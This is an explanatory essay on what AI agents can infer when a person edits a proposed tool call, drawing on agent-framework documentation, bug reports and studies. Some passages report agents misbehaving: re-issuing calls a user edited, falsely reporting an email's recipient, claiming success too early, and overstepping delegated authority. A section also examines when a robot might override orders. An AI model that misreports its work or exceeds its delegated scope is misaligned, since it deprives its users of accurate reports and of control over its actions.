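# What an agent should infer when a human edits its proposed action

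## Agents, tool calls and the moment a person edits one

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and seeing their results. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces only text on its own, but developers can connect it to software that lets it search a database, change a file, send an email or add a meeting to someone's calendar. Because some of these actions are hard to undo, developers often make the agent pause before it acts so that a person can approve, reject or edit the proposed action. An edit determines what the agent does this time and also gives it some evidence about what the person wants, usually without an explanation.

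### The loop and the tool call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The user's request goes into a prompt, the text the model receives. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. After a tool call, the software around the model runs the function and adds the output to the prompt, and the model responds again. This repeats until a response contains no tool call. Earlier messages and tool calls stay in the prompt when the user writes again, so each step can influence every later one.

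*How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a short example. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass.

A tool call consists of the name of a tool and a value for each parameter the call uses. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an open specification, defines one common format. Each tool has a unique name and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters that gives their types and marks which are required. The sample tool, `get_weather`, has one required parameter, `location`, and a call to it supplies a value such as "New York". To read a file, Codex produces a similar call to a tool named `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` and the folder in which to run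 it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model only produces a request to use a tool, and other code carries it out. After an agent produces a call to send an email, a person can still step in before the email is sent.

### Approving, rejecting and editing

The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the person the inputs before the call runs, but each developer decides how to implement this. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, describes a typical implementation. The developer lists the tools that need review. When the model proposes a call to one of them, the library saves the state of the work and waits. If the person approves, the tool runs with the values the agent proposed. If the person edits the call, it runs with the person's values. If the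 person rejects it, the tool does not run, and the model receives a notice of the rejection. The developer also chooses which responses each tool allows, so a person may be able to approve or reject a database command but not edit it.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper about robots rather than tool calls, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that a robot should treat almost anything a person does to it as a choice that reveals their preferences. The robot works out what else the person could have done and infers that they probably preferred the chosen option to the others. Somebody who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot infers that they preferred stopping to continuing. Somebody who gives the robot an improved version of its planned movement has compared the two movements and preferred the improved one.

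A rejection of a tool call resembles the off switch. It shows that the person preferred no action to the proposed one, but not what a good action would have been. A rejection does have the advantage that the person can attach a message. In LangChain's example, the person uses the message to tell the agent to write to the archive folder instead.

Approval is harder to interpret. It may mean that the person was content with the call, or at least saw nothing worth changing, but it may also mean that they did not read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. So a single approved prompt is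 weak evidence of a preference, and an approved plan is somewhat better. An action that simply ran may be no evidence at all, because a person may not have reviewed it. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans start by default in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of a person, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

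An edit is harder to make by reflex, since the person has to find a value and type a new one. It also gives the agent a complete alternative that the person accepted, which a bare rejection does not. Jeon and colleagues add that the person's choice of response is also informative. Someone who changed one value when they could have rejected the whole call presumably thought the rest worth keeping.

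An edit comes without an explanation. LangChain's edit format has fields for the tool's name and the new values, but none for a reason or for the range of cases the change should cover. By contrast, the "approve and remember" option in Anthropic's developer tools attaches a rule to the person's approval, and later calls that match the rule skip the prompt. The rule sets the scope of the approval, though only as a matter of permission.

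### The interview at 09:00

Suppose a company has several finalists for a job, and the manager asks an agent to arrange their interviews. For one of them the agent proposes this call:

`create_event(attendee, start="09:00", duration=60, video=true)`

The manager changes the start to 10:30, leaves everything else alone, and lets the call run. There is no comment. At least four explanations would account for the change:

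1. The 09:00 slot clashes with something else that day.
2. This attendee needs a later time, perhaps because of a long journey or another time zone.
3. All these interviews should start later.
4. The manager wants no meetings before 10:00 at all.

The edit looks the same in all four cases. The difference shows only when the agent makes its next proposal, because 09:00 may or may not be acceptable then.

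| Reason for the edit | Another finalist, another day | The same finalist's second interview, another day | A budget meeting next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slot clashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This attendee needs a later time | Yes | No | Yes |
| All these interviews should start later | No | No | Yes |
| No meetings before 10:00 | No | No | No |

The new value also reveals only part of what the manager wants. A manager who wants no meetings before 10:00 might still type 10:30, perhaps because interviews need preparation or because 10:30 was the next open slot. The agent can tell that 10:30 was acceptable and better than 09:00, but not whether 10:00 would also have been acceptable or 11:00 even better. As with an approval, the manager may have checked the unchanged sixty-minute length and video link and liked them, or may never have looked at them.

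People often don't mention a preference at the start, even one as firm as a manager's rule about early meetings. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants stepped in to fix errors, enforce a preference or help the agent through a difficult website. They often hadn't stated a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent go against it.

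*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system close to this example, an agent that invites speakers to a university seminar and schedules them. The organizer reviews its plans and emails, and the system turns the organizer's edits into policies and email templates for later use. In the paper's walkthrough, an organizer named Lee corrects the date format in one email, and the agent uses the corrected format in the next, which few people would object to. Later a speaker asks to present by video. The agent has no policy for this, so it asks Lee, who types "Zoom is allowed." The system then stores a rule that covers later speakers who ask for the same thing. Lee was answering a question rather than editing, but the system still generalizes from one case, and here it assumes more than it did with the date format. Lee may have meant that any speaker can use video, or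 may have been making an exception for a professor the seminar was keen to have. Long and colleagues mention interview scheduling as a task with the same structure, though they tested only seminars and similar events.

### Changed facts and evidence about preferences

The manager's edit does two different things, and an agent can go wrong by mixing them up.

It changes the facts. The interview is now at 10:30, and because the duration is still sixty minutes it ends at 11:30. If the agent writes to the attendee, the email has to give the new time. If it books a room, it has to book the room for the new hour. If it had planned to put another finalist in front of the same interviewer at 10:30, it needs a new plan. None of this depends on why the manager made the change, and an email that gives the time as 09:00 is a plain mistake under all four explanations. (The agent must of course learn that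 the call changed, and products differ in how they report that.)

The edit also doesn't show that the 09:00 slot is now free to offer to somebody else. If the manager moved the interview because of a clash, the slot was never free.

The edit is also evidence about the manager's preferences. Jeon and colleagues make the same distinction for robots: when a person pushes a robot away, the push should change what the robot is doing and also inform it about the person's preferences more generally. A guess about a preference can weaken or prove wrong as more evidence comes in, while the event stays where the manager put it until somebody moves it. Suppose the manager carefully reviews a 09:00 interview for the next finalist and approves it. It is now much less likely that the manager refuses all meetings before 10:00, but the first interview is still at 10:30.

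An agent can confuse the manager's edit with its own guess about the manager's preferences in two ways. It may treat the new time as only a suggestion and issue its original call again. It may also treat its guess as a fact and record that the manager never meets before 10:00, when the manager only moved one interview.

### The terms, applied to the example

A *preference* is what the person would choose across situations, and a single edit shows one instance of it. The manager's choice of 10:30 over 09:00 for this interview fits the preference "no meetings before 10:00", but it fits other preferences too. If 09:00 clashed with something else, the manager was acting on a preference to avoid double-booking, which has nothing to do with early mornings.

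*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Robotics papers usually call it reward, or cost when lower is better. Writing *U* for the manager's utility, the edit supports one inequality about this event:

*U*(start at 10:30) ≥ *U*(start at 09:00)

Jeon and colleagues express a person's improvement to a robot's movement as the same kind of inequality. The inequality ranks two options but does not show how much better one is or how any other start time would compare. Even this ranking assumes that the manager knew what they were doing and did not mistype.

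A *feature* is a measurable property of an action that someone can have a preference about. "Starts before 10:00" is true of the agent's call and false of the manager's. The same may be true of "overlaps another event", "starts before this attendee can arrive" and "is a finalist interview that starts early". By changing one parameter, the manager may have changed all four features. Under each explanation, a different feature mattered, and the agent can't tell from the edit alone which explanation is right.

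*Scope* is the set of situations in which an inferred preference should guide the agent. For agents that carry lessons from one session to the next, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines a lesson's scope as the set of situations in which the original interaction warrants it. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on spoken or written feedback, sorts requests into those where a piece of feedback applies, those unrelated to it, and "near-scope" requests, which look related although the feedback does not apply. If the manager wants interviews with finalists to start later, the next finalist's interview is in scope and an order for office chairs is outside it. A 09:00 interview with a journalist is near-scope, and an agent that relies on the word "interview" will wrongly apply the preference to it. One example of feedback in *RLVF*,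 "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", at least specifies which emails it covers, whereas the manager changed 09:00 to 10:30 without specifying where else the change should apply.

*Overgeneralization* is applying an inferred preference outside its proper scope. If the 09:00 slot merely clashed, an agent that stops offering 09:00 to anyone has overgeneralized. *Undergeneralization* is failing to apply the preference within its scope, so that the person has to correct the agent again. If the manager wants no meetings before 10:00, an agent that proposes 09:00 for the next finalist has undergeneralized. Let *S* be the set of situations in which the preference should guide the agent, and *A* the set in which the agent acts on it. The agent overgeneralizes in situations that are in *A* but not in *S*, and undergeneralizes in those that are in *S* but not in *A*.

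One wrong guess can produce both. Say the manager wants all finalist interviews to start later, but the agent decides that this attendee dislikes mornings. The agent then proposes 09:00 for the next finalist, which the manager notices at the approval step and has to fix. The first finalist gets the job, and months later the agent is still keeping that person's ordinary meetings out of the early morning, which the manager may never notice.

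When a person edits an agent's proposed action without giving a reason, what should the agent infer about what the person wants, and in which later situations should it act on that inference?

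## What the agent is told after an edit

The manager's interview is now in the calendar at 10:30, but the model that proposed 09:00 can't see the manager's screen. Anything it infers from the edit has to come from the messages that the surrounding software puts in its prompt, and products differ in whether those messages mention the edit.

### The sequence of messages

When the model responds again, the prompt contains the manager's request, the model's message with the tool call, and the tool's result. In the simplest design, the model's message still has the original `start="09:00"`, while the result comes from a call with `start="10:30"`. No message marks the difference, so the model can detect it only if the result includes the new time. If the calendar returns "Event created", the model will naturally assume the interview is at 09:00. If it returns "Event created, 10:30 to 11:30", the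 model can detect the mismatch but can't tell from this whether the manager changed the time or the calendar automatically moved the event to the next free slot.

The software can also remove the mismatch by overwriting the model's message with the new values. The prompt is then consistent, but it falsely shows the model proposing 10:30. The model appears to have picked an acceptable time at the first attempt, so it can't learn anything about the manager from the edit.

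Overwriting can also cause more immediate trouble. In late 2025, a LangChain user, lesong36, posted a log of an agent with an email tool in *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*. The request was to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". At the approval step, lesong36 changed these to "this is a test" and "don't reply", and the tool ran with the new values. The model's own message also contained the new values. The model then proposed a second email with the original subject and body.

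According to lesong36, the model compared the request with the result and concluded that the request was still open. This was a reasonable conclusion from those messages, which made it look as if the model had sent the wrong email by mistake. lesong36 had attached a message to the edit asking the agent to drop the original call, but that message does not appear in the log. Another user, hopegood, described the same behavior in a separate bug report, without a log.

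The test was hard because the edit contradicted the user's explicit request. Someone who asks for one thing and then edits the call into another has in effect changed the instruction, and a model that doesn't account for this may keep trying to carry out the old one. By contrast, the manager never asked for 09:00, so nothing in the request would give the model a reason to return to it.

zhangzhefang-github (2025), who proposed a fix for both reports, describes a further failure. The person changes the recipient, the email goes to the new address, and the agent then reports that it went to the old one. This may do more harm than a repeated call. The repeated call at least comes back to the approval step, where the person can stop it, but a false report may go unnoticed.

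The proposed fix went through several versions. Keeping the edited values in the model's message was not enough, so zhangzhefang-github added notes about the edit. One note sat between the tool call and its result, and OpenAI's interface rejected the whole prompt because it requires a result to come directly after the message containing the call. zhangzhefang-github then moved that note into the model's own message and added a reminder after the result. Some models, including llama-3.3-70b and gpt-3.5-turbo, still tried to run the tool again. A more emphatic reminder, with a statement that the task was complete and an instruction not to execute the tool again, stopped llama-3.3-70b from doing so. One developer checked this on one model, and current models are far stronger.

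The emphatic wording would create a new problem for the manager, because an agent that may not execute `create_event` again can't book the other finalists' interviews.

### LangChain's notice

The Python version of LangChain now leaves the original call in the model's message and by default puts a notice before the tool's result. The notice states that a human reviewer replaced the call before it ran and that the change was intentional and authorized. It then includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call" and gives the tool name and arguments that were actually used. The instruction covers only the original call, so the agent can still book the next finalist. It doesn't settle whether 09:00 would be acceptable for that finalist.

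An edit is one of four decisions that LangChain lets a reviewer make, and the model receives something different after each.

| Decision | Does the tool run? | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Yes, as proposed | The tool's result |
| Edit | Yes, with the person's values | The notice and the values that ran, then the tool's result |
| Reject | No | An error with the person's reason, or a default message not to retry |
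| Respond | No | The person's own text in place of a result |

The last of these is meant for tools for asking the user a question, where the user's answer is the result. LangChain warns developers not to use it to refuse an action, because the model would treat the refusal as a successful tool call.

Developers can reword the notice or remove it. In the JavaScript version, LangChain adds the notice only when the agent pauses separately for each call. By default, the agent pauses once for all the calls the model makes in a turn, so the model may not learn of an edit under the default settings. LangChain recommends separate pauses for new agents and plans to make them the default.

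Both versions also advise reviewers to edit conservatively, warning that significant changes may make the model re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected. A possible reason, based on the log from lesong36, is that the task looks less complete to the model the more the executed call differs from the request. In the default mode, a reviewer can even replace the tool, for example by changing a call that sends an email into one that saves a draft. Separate pauses don't allow this, according to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the reference page for this part of the library.

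For a large change, rejecting the call with a message may work better than editing it. The model then writes the new call itself, so its record matches what ran, though the person has to review a second proposal and the model may get it wrong again. A developer whose program was correcting files before the agent wrote them got similar advice in *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor. One suggested workaround was to block the write and tell the agent to issue it again with the corrected content.

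### Silent changes and reverted work

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* documents the Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. With the SDK's "approve with changes" option, the developer's code returns altered values and the tool runs with them. In May 2026 the page stated that Claude sees the result but isn't told of the change. If the user denies the call, however, Claude receives the accompanying message. Under that design, an application that lets people edit calls has to inform the model of the edits itself. Anthropic's documentation still included the option in November.

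Anthropic made the opposite choice for file edits in its extension that runs Claude Code, its coding agent, in the code editor VS Code. *Use Claude Code in VS Code* says that when the agent has to ask before changing a file, the extension shows the original and proposed versions side by side, and the user can edit the proposed text before accepting it. If the user edits it, Claude is told, so that it doesn't assume the file matches its proposal.

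The stated purpose of the message is accuracy, since an agent that is wrong about what a file contains will probably get its next change to that file wrong too. But the message can also help the agent learn the user's preferences. Once Claude knows that the user changed something, it can read the file and compare it with what it proposed.

An agent that isn't told about a human's edits may undo them. In the thread *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, a Cursor user describes reviewing the agent's work, adjusting it by hand and accepting it, only for the agent's later edits to undo the adjustments. A reply explains that manual changes are not part of the chat, so the agent usually has no information about them, and suggests telling it to reread the files. Presumably the agent was working from its own version of the file, which was still in its prompt. The same user later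 found that a newer model picked up manual changes without being prompted. This is an anecdote about old versions of one product, but any agent that builds on its own earlier output could make the same mistake. To the user, it looks as if the agent has deliberately overruled them.

### Who made the change

A program, as well as a person, can edit a tool call. In Anthropic's example of "approve with changes", a few lines of code replace `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, with `/tmp/sandbox` in every shell command. This is meant to confine the agent to one part of the disk. Because the replacement is the same for every user and task, the agent can't learn a particular user's preferences from it.

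If the agent notices the new path in a result and takes it for the user's choice, it may record that this user likes temporary files in a folder called `sandbox`, and use that folder in scripts meant for other computers. It may also start writing `/tmp/sandbox/report.txt` in its own commands. The code will find `/tmp` in that path too and change it to `/tmp/sandbox/sandbox/report.txt`.

If the agent doesn't notice the edit, it can lose track of its own files. The example rewrites only shell commands, so an agent that creates `/tmp/report.txt` with a shell command and then opens it with a separate file-reading tool would look in the original folder, where the file doesn't exist.

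A change made by policy code is still worth knowing about, because it tends to generalize more reliably than a person's edit. The sandbox rule will certainly apply to the next shell command that mentions `/tmp`, while the manager's 10:30 may not apply to the next interview. The agent should treat the rule as a fact about the application it runs in, and only that application. Letta, another toolkit for agents, has a similar example in *Permissions*, where code adds a 30-second time limit to shell commands. The agent can probably ignore this limit until a command times out, when it needs to know that the limit exists.

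The model can't do any of this if it can't tell a person's changes from a program's. Anthropic's toolkit passes new values from both through the same field. LangChain's default notice attributes every edit to a human reviewer, but its edit format has no field for who made the edit. If a developer writes a program that submits edits automatically, the notice will be false unless the developer rewords it. Even a human reviewer may not be the person the agent works for. If a colleague in the legal department edits the manager's email, the change may show what the company allows but very little about how the manager likes to write.

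Cursor has also had trouble attributing edits. In *I think there is a problem with tracking human changes*, a user describes a version that sent changes to the model labeled as human changes. When the user edited an earlier message in the conversation and resubmitted it, some code was removed as a result, and the label attributed the removal to the user. The model took this into account, which the user suspects confused it and made it repeat its mistakes. This is one person's account, but it shows that a notice naming the wrong author can be worse than no notice, because it gives the model a reason to infer a preference that nobody has.

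### What a useful notice contains

These cases suggest that a notice should give the old value, the new value, who made the change and any reason they stated. This is an argument from a handful of designs and bug reports, and an experiment might show that some models need less or more. For the manager's edit, the notice might read:

> Before this call ran, the manager changed `start` from 09:00 to 10:30. All other values ran as proposed. Reason: none given.

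Including the old value in the notice is useful even when the original call stays in the model's message, as it does in LangChain. Without it, the model has to find the difference by comparing two complete calls, which is easy with four short parameters but harder when a person has changed one sentence in a long document. In a design that overwrites the model's message, the old value appears only in the notice.

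The new value in the notice should come from the call that actually ran. In *Editing agent terminal commands still runs the original command*, a Cursor user reports that they changed a command before approving it, but the original ran anyway. A notice based on what the user typed would have misinformed the model about which command ran.

The kind of lesson the agent can draw from an edit depends on who made it, so a notice should identify the editor as the user, another reviewer, or a program.

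The reason for an edit is the part that current tools handle worst. LangChain's edit format has no field for it, and the setting for the notice takes a fixed text, which can't be changed to give the reason for each edit. An optional comment box beside the edited value would be a simple remedy, and lesong36's attempt to attach a message suggests that some people would use it. Many would leave it empty, and the notice should then include "None given" to make clear that any explanation the model comes up with for the 10:30 start is its own guess.

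## Why people change a proposed action

The four explanations for the manager's 10:30 start cover only some of the reasons people edit a tool call. Edits have at least seven kinds of cause, and how the agent should behave later depends on which one applies.

| Cause | Example | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got a fact wrong | The agent invites a finalist at an old email address, and the manager corrects `attendee` | The old address is wrong. The agent should replace it everywhere and check where it came from |
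| A lasting preference | The manager moves `start` from 09:00 to 10:30 because they want no early meetings | Later calls within the preference's scope should follow it |
| A constraint of this occasion | The manager makes the same change because of a fire drill at 09:00 | 09:00 is unavailable on that day |
| A limit on the agent's authority | The agent proposes to delete `/projects`, and the manager narrows `path` to `/projects/drafts`, the only folder it may clear | The agent should stay inside that folder and ask before going beyond it |
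| New information | A finalist has just phoned about a late train, and the manager moves `start` to 11:00 | The proposal was reasonable when the agent made it. Only the plan for that day needs to change |
| A change of mind | The manager asked for an hour, then sees how full the day is and cuts `duration` to 30 | The new length replaces the original request for this task |
| A slip by the reviewer | The manager means 10:30 and types 22:30 | Nothing about preferences. The agent should check the value |

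An agent should treat a limit on its authority more strictly than a preference, though the two may look alike. If a manager dislikes early meetings but 09:00 is the only time when everybody can meet, the agent can reasonably suggest it and explain why. But if a human has allowed it to delete only one folder, it can't decide to delete a second, even if the disk is still full.

Agents overstep such limits in many of the failures that reach the news. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents, using a broad definition of an agent that includes chatbots. Its figures are counts of reported cases, not rates. The most common failure, in 261 incidents, was that the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs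 nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 44 incidents, permission given for one purpose carried over into other activities. An edit could cause the same problem. A manager who raises one refund from $100 to $400 has authorized only that refund, and the agent shouldn't treat $400 as its new limit.

### What users and developers object to

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* provides some direct evidence about people's reasons. Twenty people each did twenty web tasks with an agent, ten that the researchers chose and ten of their own, and could take over at any point. The researchers then analyzed the participants' notes and written answers to find out why they had stepped in.

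Some participants were correcting errors. The agent might pick a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeat the same useless action until the user broke the loop. Others were enforcing a preference, but the researchers grouped two rather different situations under this heading. In the first, the user had never mentioned the preference, as with the brand of toothpaste. In the second, the user had asked for shoes "under $100" and the agent had ignored the limit. An agent can learn a new preference from the first kind of intervention, but it should learn to read the request more carefully from the second.

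Participants also stepped in to help with captchas, awkward menus and pages that failed to load, and a few took over early to prevent a mistake they expected. These interventions show what the agent couldn't do, or what the person feared it couldn't do. They are probably rarer with tool calls, which don't require the agent to navigate a web page.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted what leads developers to correct coding agents. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed almost half of these for lack of evidence, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then gave each episode one or more labels for what had gone wrong.

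| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

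The model also labeled why each episode had happened.

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11.1% |
| It expanded the task | 9.5% |
| It lost track of something from earlier in the conversation | 4.3% |
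| Its usual habits overrode an explicit constraint | 2.4% |

Developers objected more often because the agent had ignored a clear instruction than because the instruction was incomplete. After an edit, an agent should therefore reread the request before inferring a new preference.

These percentages don't measure how common each cause is among silent edits, because Tang and colleagues counted only objections that developers put into words. They also didn't try to assess preferences, which chat logs can't reliably show. They expect their data to include most of the broken constraints, which people tend to complain about, but fewer of the small coding errors that people simply fix.

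The cause was also the hardest thing to label consistently. Two human experts agreed on the cause in 65% of 100 sampled episodes, and the model matched their final labels in 72%. The experts and the model all worked from records that described each episode and quoted the conversation. An agent that sees only a changed value will often have less evidence about the cause.

About 90% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, without damaging the software. Only 9.3% had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. When one session contained such an episode, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% otherwise. This may be because agents didn't carry corrections forward or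 because some projects are harder than others.

Developers took over most often, in 13.3% of resolved cases, when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *When Should Users Check?*, in which eight people each supervised agents on five tasks. In two of the forty trials, the participant downloaded the agent's file and fixed it by hand because the errors were minor. People may edit without comment mainly when a fix is easier to make than to explain, so a missing comment doesn't show that the reason was trivial or that it applied only once.

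### Telling the causes apart

The type of parameter a person edits gives the agent an initial clue about the reason. An email address or account number is usually either right or wrong, so a person who edits one is probably correcting a fact. The wording of a subject line is mostly a matter of taste. A folder, a spending amount or a list of people with access often sets a limit on what the agent may do. A change to a start time is harder to interpret, because any of the seven causes could explain it.

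The agent can often check whether the old value was false. If the staff directory gives a different address from the one the agent proposed, the proposed address was wrong, regardless of who reviewed the call. But a single parameter can involve both facts and preferences. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets for a family. When it couldn't find the child's price, it often estimated one, and replacing that estimate with the real price would correct a fact. But the aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this and wanted different calculations, such as using the average, the highest price or the weekend price. None of these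 was false, so an edit from one to another would show what that person preferred.

What the agent could have known also matters. Suppose the agent rechecks the calendar after the manager's edit and finds a clash at 09:00. If it had access to that entry all along, it made an avoidable error and should check more carefully next time. If somebody added the entry a minute ago, the edit reflects new information and the agent did nothing wrong. If there is no clash, the edit is more likely to reflect a preference, though the manager may have a reason that isn't in any calendar.

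The person's own words are usually the best evidence of why they changed an action. If a manager moves an interview from 09:00 to 10:30 and writes "She's flying in that morning", the comment explains the new time and gives the agent little reason to move anyone else's interview. The original request can also help explain the change. If the manager had asked for 09:00, the agent didn't miss a preference. The manager probably changed their mind, learned something new or made a slip.

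People change their minds often enough that the agent should expect it. Several participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues revised their goals after seeing partial results, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they had seen the menu. An edit may therefore reflect a new preference rather than one the person had all along. Someone who forgot to mention the toothpaste they always buy will probably want it next month, but someone who added a dish because it looked good on the menu may not want it again. Both people voice the preference only after the agent acts, so the agent can't tell from the timing alone whether the preference will last.

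### What an unedited approval shows

If the manager leaves a value alone, the agent can reasonably conclude that the value was fine only if the manager would have noticed a bad one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who click "approve" many times develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

Anthropic has also tested how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

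A short calculation shows how little an approval then reveals. Suppose reviewers approve every acceptable call and catch a fraction *c* of the unacceptable ones. An approval multiplies the odds that the call was acceptable by:

1 / (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.136, this is about 1.16. If the agent thought a call was 80% likely to be acceptable before the review, it should think it about 82% likely afterward. With *c* at 0.05, the probability rises only to about 81%. A reviewer who caught nine bad calls in ten would raise the probability to almost 98%.

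The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, although they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic published the result to support its move to automated checks. A manager might also spot an unwelcome 09:00 start more easily than a tester spots a dangerous command. But the manager might dislike the time slightly and approve it anyway.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people knowingly accept flaws like this. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes they wanted and decided that was "probably good enough." Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and trusted the answer anyway. So even an attentive person's approval can mean that the result was tolerable, or that checking it seemed like too much work.

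Careful reviewers miss errors too. In a second study by the same researchers, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a negligible difference with only twelve people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary one (3.6). So the agent may not learn much about whether its proposal was right by asking reviewers how sure they are.

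An approval also means different things from different people. The researchers who studied web agents found one group of users who rarely stepped in and another who often did. Leaving a value alone is weak evidence that someone in the first group liked it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when a task is complex or something looks unusual. An agent that counted only approvals would miss this supervision.

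Software can make approvals more informative by asking for them at better moments. Zhou and colleagues built a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work. It schedules more checks where the agent is less reliable. They tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents whose errors the researchers had planted. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study did not measure how closely people read each proposal, but an agent can probably infer more about each step from an approval that covers three recent steps than from one that covers thirty.

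### When the edit is the mistake

Suppose the manager means to type 10:30 but enters 22:30. In LangChain and similar tools, the edited call runs as soon as the manager submits it, and the model receives the edit only afterward. To flag the mistake before creating the event, the software would have to pass the edited call to the model or another check first.

The agent could go further and act on what it thinks the manager wants, even against the edit. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine when this would help. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The person knows the utility *U* of each action and the robot does not. The person tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

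P(order *a*) ∝ exp(*U*(*a*) / *β*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. If there are two possible start times whose utilities differ by 2, the person orders the better one about 73% of the time when *β* is 2 and about 98% of the time when *β* is 0.5.

The robot assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an action's features, and it estimates the weights from all the orders so far. It then takes the action with the highest estimated utility, whether or not the person ordered it. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that does this optimally, with a correct model of the person, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. In the long run it does better, unless the person never makes mistakes. The robot can learn what the person generally wants from many orders, even though any one of them may be a mistake. For example, an agent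 that has seen the manager choose mid-morning for thirty interviews has good reason to suspect that 22:30 is a typing error.

This gives the agent very little reason to overrule a single edit, because its advantage comes from having seen many edits. Milli and colleagues also show that a robot that simply picks the weights that make the orders so far most likely will obey the first order, as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Disobedience can eventually gain the most when people are error-prone, but their orders are also less informative, so the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

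The proof also depends on the robot considering the right features. In simulations with ten features, robots that were missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Suppose the manager is in London and the next finalist is in Tokyo. In winter, 22:30 in London is 07:30 the next morning in Tokyo. An agent that considers the manager's usual hours but not the finalist's location would mistake the manager's deliberate choice of 22:30 for an error and change it.

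Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders, ten in their experiment, and checks whether its model can explain each one as the best available action. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The test improved the performance of robots that lacked features and didn't hurt that of robots with complete models. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" until their models are more reliable.

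The model also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. If a manager started holding evening interviews, the robot would mistake the new orders for repeated typing errors, at least until it had seen enough of them to revise its estimate.

An agent that works through tool calls can also ask the person, an option this model leaves out. It should normally carry out an edit even if it would have chosen differently, since the person may know something it doesn't. But if the new value contradicts the person's own instructions or a fact the agent can check, and the result would be hard to undo, the agent should raise the conflict first where the software allows it. If the manager asks for a $50 refund and then types 5000 into the call, a short question takes little time and could prevent a $4,950 overpayment. An agent should also check when it has reason to doubt that the person is allowed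 to make the change. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control.

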